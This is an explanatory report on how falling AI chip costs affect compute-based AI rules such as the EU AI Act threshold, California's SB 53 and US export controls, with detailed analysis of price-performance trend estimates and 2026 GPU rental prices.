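# The falling cost of AI hardware and how long rules based on computing power can last

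## Why the price of computing matters to rules on AI

In artificial intelligence, compute means the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, or the hardware that supplies it. Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting compute. Governments already do this. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and the European Union and California have since used a set amount of computation to determine which developers have extra safety duties.

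Rules based on computing power depend on the most capable models being expensive to build. Building one takes so much hardware that few organisations can pay for it, and a project of that size is hard to hide. But chips deliver more computation per dollar every year, so a rule written around today's costs will cover different people and different abilities some years from now. How long a rule keeps working depends on what it measures and which costs are falling.

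### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output. To train it, the developer feeds it data in small pieces called tokens (for text, a word or part of a word), compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A large training run repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference, which means running the finished model, computes outputs without changing the parameters.

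Training and running an AI model both consist mostly of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each such operation is a FLOP, or floating-point operation. FLOP counts total operations, like kilometres travelled, while FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token of data, and running the model takes about two FLOP per parameter for every token it processes. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need about 9×10^24 FLOP to train. An answer of a thousand tokens would need about 2×10^14 FLOP, so training would take as much computation as about 45 billion such answers.

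The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s when it stores each number in 16 bits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a training run achieves 30 per cent of that peak. At this rate, a single H100 would take more than 10,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and about 39,000 of them would take 100 days. The chips have to exchange results constantly during training, so developers connect them with fast links, usually in one data centre, to form what engineers call a cluster.

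Running one copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. The chips must hold the model's parameters in memory, and 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 200 gigabytes, which requires three H100s. Sastry and colleagues estimated that the largest models of early 2024 needed perhaps a few dozen chips. Serving millions of customers requires many copies, and Google attributed 60 per cent of the energy its machine-learning work used between 2019 and 2021 to inference. Large training runs and large commercial services are therefore conspicuous, while a single copy in private hands is not. This difference is a main reason why so many rules apply at the training stage.

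Sastry and colleagues use an early-2024 price of about $5.60 to rent an H100 for an hour. At that price, and with the same inputs, a run of 2×10^25 FLOP (the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-4) costs a little over $100 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $520 million. They give "no less than $100 million" for the larger run, but that figure comes from a calculation for GPT-4.

### Four properties that make compute governable

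Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because a few companies dominate its supply.

Large computing clusters can be detected because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, such as one that Amazon's cloud business announced, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Its owner needs permits, a large power connection and a building that usually shows up in satellite images. An owner could still hide the chips underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal which computations run there.

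Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A chip that is busy with one job is also unavailable for another. Data, algorithms and trained models lack this property because anyone with a copy can make more at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Computing power is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up the speed, memory and bandwidth of each. There is no comparable unit for the talent of a research team.

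A government can influence nearly the whole supply of advanced AI chips if it can influence a few firms. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for making the most advanced chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors in February 2024.

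Cheaper hardware weakens some of these properties more than others. It weakens detectability most directly. If a new chip does the work of several old ones, a run of a given size needs fewer chips and a smaller building. It also needs less power if energy use per FLOP falls along with the price, which is a separate trend. Excludability weakens once the hardware for a worrying job is cheap enough to sell in shops, because a retailer of home graphics cards cannot practically screen every buyer. Counting operations remains as easy as before, apart from complications over precision (the number of bits that store each number). A lower price does not by itself make the industry less concentrated, since the cheaper chips come from the same few factories. Export restrictions are the larger threat to concentration, because they give the countries they target a strong reason to build their own supply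 chain.

### Training thresholds, chip limits and cluster limits

Existing rules use these properties in three ways. A training threshold imposes a duty when the total FLOP used to train a model passes a set level. A chip limit restricts the sale of individual chips above a set level of performance. A cluster limit applies to the combined speed of chips that work together.

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known training threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The figure remains in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces. Providers of such models must notify the Commission and assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. A provider above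 the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission's guidelines set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for which models count as general-purpose at all. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count of at least 201 models of that size.

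Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency. It is unclear whether the Commission will act. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months.

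California set its threshold ten times higher. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws. The count includes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers do after the original training run. Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report on a new model and report critical safety incidents. The heavier duties, such as writing and following a public plan for managing catastrophic risk, fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A small company that reaches 10^26 operations because chips have become cheap would face only the lighter duties. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions,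 but the legislature would have to act on the advice.

New York's RAISE Act covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

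The American export controls of October 2022 are the main example of a chip limit. They barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most useful for AI, and the government revised them a year later. Both versions targeted data-centre hardware and exempted consumer products such as gaming cards. Sastry and colleagues warned that the growing power of consumer chips could undo that distinction.

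President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required large computing clusters to be reported. The limit was a combined speed above 10^20 operations per second for chips in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order also set a training threshold of 10^26 operations, and a much lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a specialised model can be powerful at small scale. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it is still an example of how two limits can fail to match. At the H100's 16-bit speed, it takes about 100,000 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second. A 10^26 run could be completed in 100 days on 39,000 of those chips, well short of the cluster limit, so the government would have learned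 of the run only through the developer's separate duty to report it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper computing helps both small and large developers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance.

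Suppose that one dollar buys 2×10^17 FLOP, close to the early-2024 rental price above, and that some ability appears in models trained with 10^25 FLOP. One developer has $10 million to spend on a training run and another has $500 million. Suppose also that training methods stay the same and the price of computing halves three times.

| Price halvings so far | Cost of the ability | What $10 million buys | What $500 million buys |
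|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 million | 2×10^24 FLOP | 1×10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | $25 million | 4×10^24 FLOP | 2×10^26 FLOP |
| 2 | $12.5 million | 8×10^24 FLOP | 4×10^26 FLOP |
| 3 | $6.25 million | 1.6×10^25 FLOP | 8×10^26 FLOP |

After the third halving, the small developer can train a model with the ability and crosses the EU's threshold for the first time. The large developer could do both from the start and still has fifty times as much compute. If more compute continues to produce better models, new abilities, including dangerous ones, will tend to appear first at the large developer and later at the small one. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between the two a critical period, in which governments and companies can prepare defences.

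Pilz and colleagues relax the simplifying assumption that budgets are fixed. Large developers had been doubling their spending on training runs about every two years, which widens the gap and explains why the cost of a leading model kept rising while each FLOP got cheaper. A ceiling on useful performance narrows the gap. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that extra compute gained the leaders almost nothing while everyone else caught up. A leader can also give others its abilities at once by releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People disagree about whether oversight of the leading developers is enough when abilities spread in these ways.

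### Dollars per FLOP and FLOP per ability

Talk of AI "getting cheaper" combines two trends. Better hardware lowers the price of each FLOP. Software progress, meaning better training methods, model designs and data, lowers the number of FLOP needed for a given ability. Pilz and colleagues describe these trends with two functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ represents the state of hardware, and that budget yields performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ represents the state of algorithms. Performance for a given investment is therefore *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), which rises when either hardware or algorithms improve.

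The paper's main example shows how unequally hardware and software can contribute to falling costs. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of at least 200. On the paper's averages over longer periods, computation per dollar doubled about every two years, and the compute that this task required halved every nine months. At those rates, four years of hardware improvement would cut the cost by a factor of 4, and four years of software improvement by a factor of about 40. Together they make 160, not far from the observed fall, with most of it due to software. Image classification is one narrow task, however, and the rate may differ for other kinds of model.

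Improvements in hardware and software affect a training threshold differently. When only hardware improves, a training run of 10^25 FLOP produces the same ability as before, so the threshold still marks that ability correctly. But more developers can afford to cross it, which gives the regulator more of them to supervise. When software improves, developers can reach the same ability with fewer FLOP, and models that the legislature meant to cover fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold would spare the regulator the extra cases but exempt even more of those models.

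A threshold in dollars can cover fewer models as computing gets cheaper. New York's original bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in compute, as MultiState notes. At early-2024 rental prices, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $520 million, so any model above the operations threshold would also have passed the dollar threshold. Once prices had fallen a little more than fivefold, a developer could have trained the same model for under $100 million, and the bill would not have covered it.

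## Measuring how fast AI chips get cheaper

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, has published estimates that computation per dollar grows by 30 per cent a year and by 49 per cent a year. The price of computing falls fivefold in about six years at the slower rate and about four at the faster. The estimates differ mainly because they cover different chips, prices and years.

### Building a price-performance series

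A chip's price-performance is its computing speed divided by its price. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. The chip's peak speed at 16-bit precision is 990 trillion FLOP/s, so each dollar bought about 38 billion FLOP/s. To find a trend, researchers repeat this calculation for many chips, adjust the prices for inflation and plot the results against time.

The usual next step is to fit an exponential curve, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, do:

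Y = αe^(βt)

Here Y is price-performance in year t, α sets the starting level and β sets the growth rate. The yearly gain is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. If β is 0.262, performance per dollar rises 30 per cent a year and doubles every 2.6 years.

Before fitting a trend, the researcher has to choose a numerical precision, a set of chips, a price and a measure of inflation. Each choice changes the result, and the choice of precision can change it severalfold.

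### Precision

Forecasters used to assume that computing became ten times cheaper about every four years, so that a dollar bought 78 per cent more each year. AI Impacts' *Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing* (2017) checked whether this was still true. It used Wikipedia's figures for the peak speeds and launch prices of Nvidia and AMD graphics processing units (GPUs) and Intel's Xeon Phi processors. For 32-bit calculations, the price of a given speed was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, a gain of only 15 to 26 per cent a year. Archived price lists from the benchmarking site Passmark showed a tenfold fall in 12 years. The data were poor, and Grace (2017), who announced the result, called looking up prices and speeds "a real mess", with conflicting numbers everywhere. But the two sources gave similar answers despite using quite different measures of speed.

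Two years later, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2019) showed that the result depended heavily on the choice of 32 bits. A tenfold fall in price takes 17 years at 32 bits, 10 years at 16 bits, and 5 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in a single step. Computing power per dollar therefore grows by about 15, 26 and 58 per cent a year, respectively. Epoch AI later suspected that the fastest rate rested on only nine data points, too few to trust.

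Precision matters this much because chip designers have concentrated on lower-precision arithmetic. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and, in 2017, tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores gives about a tenfold gain. A series that stays with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic misses this gain. If the series instead switches to tensor cores when they appear, the fitted curve spreads a one-time gain over many years as if it were part of a steady trend.

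Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold gain in AI computing between its P100 chip of 2016 and its B200 of 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this compares the P100's 19 trillion operations per second at 16 bits with the B200's 20,000 trillion at 4 bits. The B200 figure also assumes sparse data, in which at least half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. If each halving of precision doubles the speed, going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four, and sparsity for a factor of two. The remaining gain of about 130-fold is in speed per chip and is not adjusted for the B200's higher price.

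### Which chips to count

In 2022 Epoch AI assembled the largest of the older datasets, covering 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, with speeds measured at 32-bit precision. Performance per dollar grew 33 per cent a year across the dataset, doubling every 2.46 years. It doubled every 2.07 years (40 per cent a year) for 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known models, and every 2.95 years (26 per cent a year) for the best-performing GPUs of each month.

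The rate for the training GPUs may overstate progress in hardware. If laboratories spent more on better chips as the field grew, the chips in their papers would improve faster than chips in general. The group is also small, and the 95 per cent interval for its doubling time, 1.54 to 3.13 years, includes the figure for the whole dataset. Epoch AI chose a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for a narrower dataset. Most AI users buy Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and the researchers think a mixed dataset gives too much weight to chips that hardly anyone uses for AI. They collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, and found that performance per dollar rose 41 per cent a year at 16 bits and 31 per cent at 32 bits. The higher rate includes the one-time gains described above, because they use 32-bit speeds for chips made before 2016 (which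 had no 16-bit hardware) and tensor-core speeds from 2017. They left about a third of the GPUs out of the price calculations because they could find no reliable launch price.

Giving every chip model equal weight can also mislead. A chip that sold a few thousand units then counts as much as one that sold millions, so the series reflects the chips on offer, which may not be the ones people bought.

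### Card, server or rent

The price of a single chip model can vary. Nvidia usually gives no official retail price for its most advanced data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate. One Epoch AI dataset gives the H100 a release price of $34,000, while another uses $30,000 for purchases in 2023. Using the lower price raises the chip's calculated performance per dollar by 13 per cent.

The price of the chip also leaves out much of what a developer pays for. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the full cost of developing leading models such as GPT-4, including staff. Other server parts made up 15 to 22 per cent of that cost, and the network that links the servers made up 9 to 13 per cent. Including these parts always lowers the estimate of how much computation a dollar buys, and it can also change the trend. Suppose a chip costs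 $30,000 and its share of the rest of the server costs $10,000. The next chip is three times as fast and costs $45,000, while the rest of the server costs the same as before. Counting chips alone, performance per dollar doubles. Counting the server, it rises by a factor of 2.2, because the same $10,000 now supports a much faster chip. If the price of the rest of the server rose faster than the price of the chip, counting chips alone would instead overstate the improvement.

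In October 2024, Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar for leading data-centre chips had improved by about 30 per cent a year, after adjusting for inflation. To estimate the price of each GPU, Epoch took the price of a DGX, Nvidia's own server with eight GPUs, at the time the GPU came out and divided it by eight.

Many smaller developers rent AI chips instead of buying them. At the early-2024 rate of $5.60 an hour, renting one H100 continuously for a year costs about $49,000, well above the $28,000 purchase price that Epoch AI gives for that year. The rent also covers the server, electricity, building and the provider's profit. Shortages can push rents up even while new chips continue to improve. A series built on rents therefore shows what customers currently pay for computing, but it is a poor measure of technical progress.

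Inflation makes a smaller difference. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is 49 per cent a year after adjusting for inflation and 45 per cent before. Del Sozzo and colleagues use unadjusted prices, so their 41 per cent would be a few points higher after adjustment. The choice of price index also matters a little. The 2024 estimate used a producer price index for the data industry. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the American consumer price index, on the grounds that it reflects what else the money could have bought. An index that rises more slowly gives a smaller gain, because less of a chip's higher price counts as inflation.

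### What a change of 30 per cent means

If performance per dollar rises 30 per cent in a year, the price of a given amount of performance falls by 23 per cent, because it costs 1/1.30, or 77 per cent, of what it did. Readers often take "30 per cent a year" to mean that the price falls by 30 per cent. That would be a faster change, since each dollar would then buy 1/0.70 times as much performance, a gain of 43 per cent.

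If performance per dollar grows by a fraction *g* each year, the price of a given amount of computing falls by 1 − 1/(1 + *g*) each year, and performance per dollar doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Small differences in the yearly rate compound over time, as the last column shows for a computing job that costs $100 million today.

| Reported change | Gain in performance per dollar | Fall in the price of the same performance | Doubling time | Cost of the job after five years |
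|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar rises 30% a year | 30% | 23% | 2.6 years | $27 million |
| Price falls 30% a year | 43% | 30% | 1.9 years | $17 million |
| Performance per dollar rises 49% a year | 49% | 33% | 1.7 years | $14 million |

Both readings of the 2024 figure appear in published sources. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), a widely cited annual survey, describes hardware costs as "dropping 30% per year". Epoch AI's own wording supports the slower reading. Its piece by Rahman (2024) is titled *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, and the announcement of the underlying database describes leading chips as becoming "30% more cost-effective with each passing year". Del Sozzo and colleagues also record the figure as a gain in progress per dollar.

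Chip prices support the same conclusion. According to the same Stanford report, the speed of machine-learning hardware grew 43 per cent a year. Flagship chips became several times more expensive during those years. That fits better with a 30 per cent yearly gain in performance per dollar, which implies that chip prices rose about 10 per cent a year, than with a 30 per cent yearly fall in the price of a given level of performance, which implies that they stayed flat. A 30 per cent gain in performance per dollar is equivalent to a 23 per cent price fall, so the correct figure for the 2024 estimate is a fall of 23 per cent a year.

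### Weighting by sales

For its newest estimate, Epoch AI added up the peak computing power of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, then divided each quarter's total by the amount spent on those chips. Each chip therefore counts in proportion to the money spent on it. The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Prices are for the chip or module, not the whole server.

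To compare chips that work at different precisions, each chip is given a score equal to its operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. By this measure, a dollar bought 5.6×10^11 bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4×10^12 at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is an increase of 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent.

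Performance per dollar improved by only about 6 per cent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year. The improvement came mainly from a change in which chips people bought, since individual chips changed little in performance per dollar. In the third quarter of 2024, about 70 per cent of spending went to the H100 and the closely related H200. By the end of 2025, nearly 80 per cent went to the GB200 and GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which offer 1.8 and 2.3 times as much computing power per dollar as an H100.

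Government policy affects a sales-weighted figure too. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, and in Epoch AI's data it gives less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for about a tenth of spending in the third quarter of 2024. Without it, average performance per dollar that quarter would have been about 8 per cent higher. The average stayed flat partly because of limits on what Nvidia could sell to China, but mostly because customers were still buying H100s.

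| Study | Chips | Price used | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | GPUs and Xeon Phi, 32-bit | Launch price | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021, 32-bit | Price of the GPU | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-centre chips | One eighth of a server | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025, 16-bit | Launch price, not adjusted for inflation | 41% | 2.0 years |
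| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | Estimated price paid | 49% | 1.7 years |

Data series covering a decade or more of AI hardware mostly support a gain of 30 to 40 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, still gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32 per cent a year, and describes Blackwell as a continuation of that pattern. The 49 per cent estimate is the best guide to what buyers received between 2023 and 2025, but it covers only three years and depends heavily on one change of chip generation. A three-year window ending in mid-2024 would probably have shown much slower progress.

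### From the P100 to the H100

Computing can become cheaper even as chips become more expensive. Nvidia's flagship P100 cost $5,700 in 2016, and its flagship H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, according to Epoch AI. The H100 cost six times as much but performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so it was about a hundred times faster (6 × 17 = 102).

The published seventeenfold gain in computation per dollar is more than the two chips' speeds at equal precision can explain. At 16 bits, the P100 reaches 19 trillion FLOP/s and the H100 reaches 990 trillion, which is 52 times as fast. The H100's price is six times as high, so it provides 8.7 times as much computation per dollar, about half the published gain. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the remaining factor of two could come from measuring the H100 with numbers half as long as the P100's. In that case, only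 the factor of 8.7 comes from better hardware at the same precision. Counting the H100's speed on sparse data would also add a factor of two.

A 17-fold gain over six years works out to 60 per cent a year, and an 8.7-fold gain to 43 per cent. Even the lower rate overstates the usual pace of improvement, because the comparison starts with the P100, Nvidia's last flagship before tensor cores, and so includes the whole benefit of their introduction.

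Epoch AI has since extended the comparison to the GB300. In 2025 dollars, that chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did and has roughly 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. The comparison multiplies speed by the number of bits to adjust for lower precision, but this only partly removes the effect for the GB300, because Nvidia gave this generation unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, the processor in the GB300, at about 14,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 4,500 trillion at 8 bits, a ratio of 3.1 rather than the usual 2.

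The factor of 200 is consistent with the GB300's 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the GB300 would have about 120 times the P100's performance and be about 21 times as cost-effective. The same adjustment lowers the sales-weighted trend in Epoch AI's quarterly data from 49 per cent a year to roughly 40, because more than half of all spending at the end of 2025 went to the GB300. The 4-bit figures apply only where a developer can do the job with 4-bit numbers. Common formats for AI have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so further gains from shorter formats will be hard to find.

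### Why peak speed misleads

All the estimates in the table use peak speed, which manufacturers calculate from a chip's design. AI Impacts considered this harmless for measuring trends because it assumed that real speed is a roughly constant fraction of peak speed. There are reasons to doubt that assumption.

One is memory, which has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. A chip has to fetch two numbers from memory before it can multiply them. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, the rate at which Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can read from memory rose only 8 per cent a year per dollar, and the amount of memory rose 9 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for 16-bit arithmetic. Over ten years, those rates would multiply arithmetic performance per dollar by about 31 and memory reading speed per dollar by 2.2.

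This slows down some jobs but not others. A model with 30 billion parameters at 16 bits fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every parameter, which takes about 18 milliseconds at the 3.35 terabytes per second that SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives for the H100. The arithmetic, at two FLOP per parameter, takes 0.06 milliseconds at peak speed. A new chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory would produce that token no sooner. Arithmetic speed matters much more in training and in busy services that answer many users together, because the chip processes many tokens each time it reads the parameters.

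Memory speed does not fall behind arithmetic speed in every generation. The B200 reads from memory at 8 terabytes per second, 2.4 times the H100's rate. SemiAnalysis lists the B200's 4-bit speed as 9,000 trillion FLOP/s. Speed usually halves each time the number of bits doubles, which implies about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 2.3 times the H100's speed. Memory therefore kept pace with arithmetic at equal precision, and fell behind only if the comparison counts the B200's faster 4-bit operations.

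Slow links between chips also keep them below peak speed, because each chip sits idle while it waits for results from the others. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves, and Sastry and colleagues assumed it was 30 per cent for large training runs. A small drop in utilisation can cancel much of an advertised gain. If a new chip doubles peak speed per dollar but utilisation falls from 40 to 30 per cent, actual speed per dollar rises by a factor of only 1.5 (2 × 30/40). Even a chip on its own may fall short of its peak, because Nvidia calculates that figure at a clock speed the chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot.

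Peak speed can also understate progress. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that adds memory and communication between chips to its measure of inference. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both numbers include growth in the number of chips sold. Their ratio implies that each unit of computing power became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. A series based on FLOP/s is still the natural choice for a regulator interested in training runs, because training thresholds count operations, but it is a much weaker guide to the cost of using a model.

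### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look cheap

In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on an H100 at its 2025 price. The figure was 4.4 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 2.3 for Nvidia's GB300. These ratios depend on price as well as performance, so they don't show that Google and Amazon build far better chips.

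Much of the difference may arise because the data use selling prices for Nvidia's chips but estimated manufacturing costs for Google's and Amazon's. Nvidia's prices include its large profit. Google and Amazon designed these chips mainly for their own data centres, and Epoch AI estimates what they pay their manufacturing partners. An outside developer could not buy a chip at that cost. It would usually rent one through Google's or Amazon's cloud service, and the data leave out the profit on the rental. The v6e would be no better value than a GB300 if an outside buyer had to pay 2.5 times Google's cost. The same would be true of Trainium2 at 1.9 times Amazon's cost.

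The low figures help estimate how much computing Google or Amazon can afford for its own models, which should matter to a regulator of the largest developers. Market prices are the right measure for estimating how many other developers can afford a training run. The choice between them has little effect on the overall trend so far, because the v6e and Trainium2 together accounted for only about 5 per cent of spending at the end of 2025. Leaving out both chips would lower that quarter's average by about 6 per cent.

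This will matter more now that Google and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, have begun to sell the chips directly to outside customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* says in its notes on method that future TPU costs will reflect the average price paid by all customers. When that happens, the measured performance per dollar of a TPU could fall even though the chip is just as fast and costs Google no more.

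## Judging whether the fall in prices will continue

Purchase data show that a dollar buys 30 to 50 per cent more computing each year. But during 2026, the hourly rent for the same AI chip rose. A forecaster has to estimate how much of that increase comes from a shortage, which will end at some point, and how much comes from a slowdown in the technology, which may not end.

### Rents in 2026

A B200 chip rented for about $3.20 an hour in early 2025, and the price later fell to $2.80, according to Financial Times figures in TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*. By early December 2026 it had more than tripled from that low, to $8.92, on the index of Ornn, a trading platform for computing power.

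Old chips became more expensive too. The H100 dates from 2022, yet its rent on Ornn's index rose 22 per cent in a month to $3.28 in early September. Companies that could not get newer chips had turned to it, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. In April, half the providers that responded to SemiAnalysis' survey for *The Great GPU Shortage* had no H100s or H200s left to rent out, and customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) argues that older chips also remain useful for running open-weight models, so a new generation does not make them obsolete.

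The market cooled in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". In the same outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers said that some start-ups had rented more than they needed. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), SpaceX, which rents chips to AI developers, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12. Anthropic chose not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to others at 23 per cent below the market rate. One likely cause is a new American rule that stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which frees those chips for other customers.

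These cuts brought rents down from a peak but left them far above their summer level. On 4 December, 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reported that rents were broadly steady across three indices. Ornn's B200 rent was still 40 per cent higher than three months earlier.

The cooling may also not have extended to the hardware that matters most for large training runs. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in high rents, but the pattern is plausible. At the 30 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 17,000 B200s working together, and few owners can offer that many.

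### Why indices of the same chip disagree

In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour on one measure and $3.53 on another. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) explains how the two differ. The lower figure comes from completed rentals at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) and gives more weight to larger deals. The higher figure is the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates from 34 providers.

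Large customers usually negotiate discounts, so weighting a price index by volume lowers it. Suppose one provider rents out 900 chips at $2.50 an hour each, a second rents out 80 at $3.50 and a third rents out 20 at $5. The average price per chip is $2.63 an hour, but the median advertised price is $3.50. The average is closer to what a large developer pays, and the median is closer to what a new customer would pay.

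Indices also differ in the length of contract they cover, the providers they include and how they treat unusual deals. Price changes are therefore meaningful only within one index, and even there a week is too short to judge a trend. In the last week of November, the H200's rent rose 14.7 per cent and the B300's fell 5.7 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The table combines that article's prices for 28 November with each chip's peak 16-bit speed.

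| Chip | Rent per hour | Peak speed, FLOP/s | Peak FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 990 trillion | 1.2×10^18 |
| H200 | $6.88 | 990 trillion | 5.2×10^17 |
| B200 | $9.52 | 2,250 trillion | 8.5×10^17 |
| B300 | $10.85 | 2,250 trillion | 7.5×10^17 |

The oldest chip offered the most arithmetic for the money. The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, but it rented for 2.3 times as much, evidently because it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads from it faster.

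In early 2024, an H100 rented for $5.60 an hour, which gave 6.4×10^17 peak FLOP per dollar. That figure has since risen by a factor of 1.9 for someone who still rents H100s and 1.3 for someone who now rents B200s, or roughly 26 and 11 per cent a year. The comparison is rough because the 2024 price and the 2026 index may not cover the same kind of deal. Still, both rates are below the 30 to 40 per cent a year in the long series based on purchase prices, and the B200 rate is far below it.

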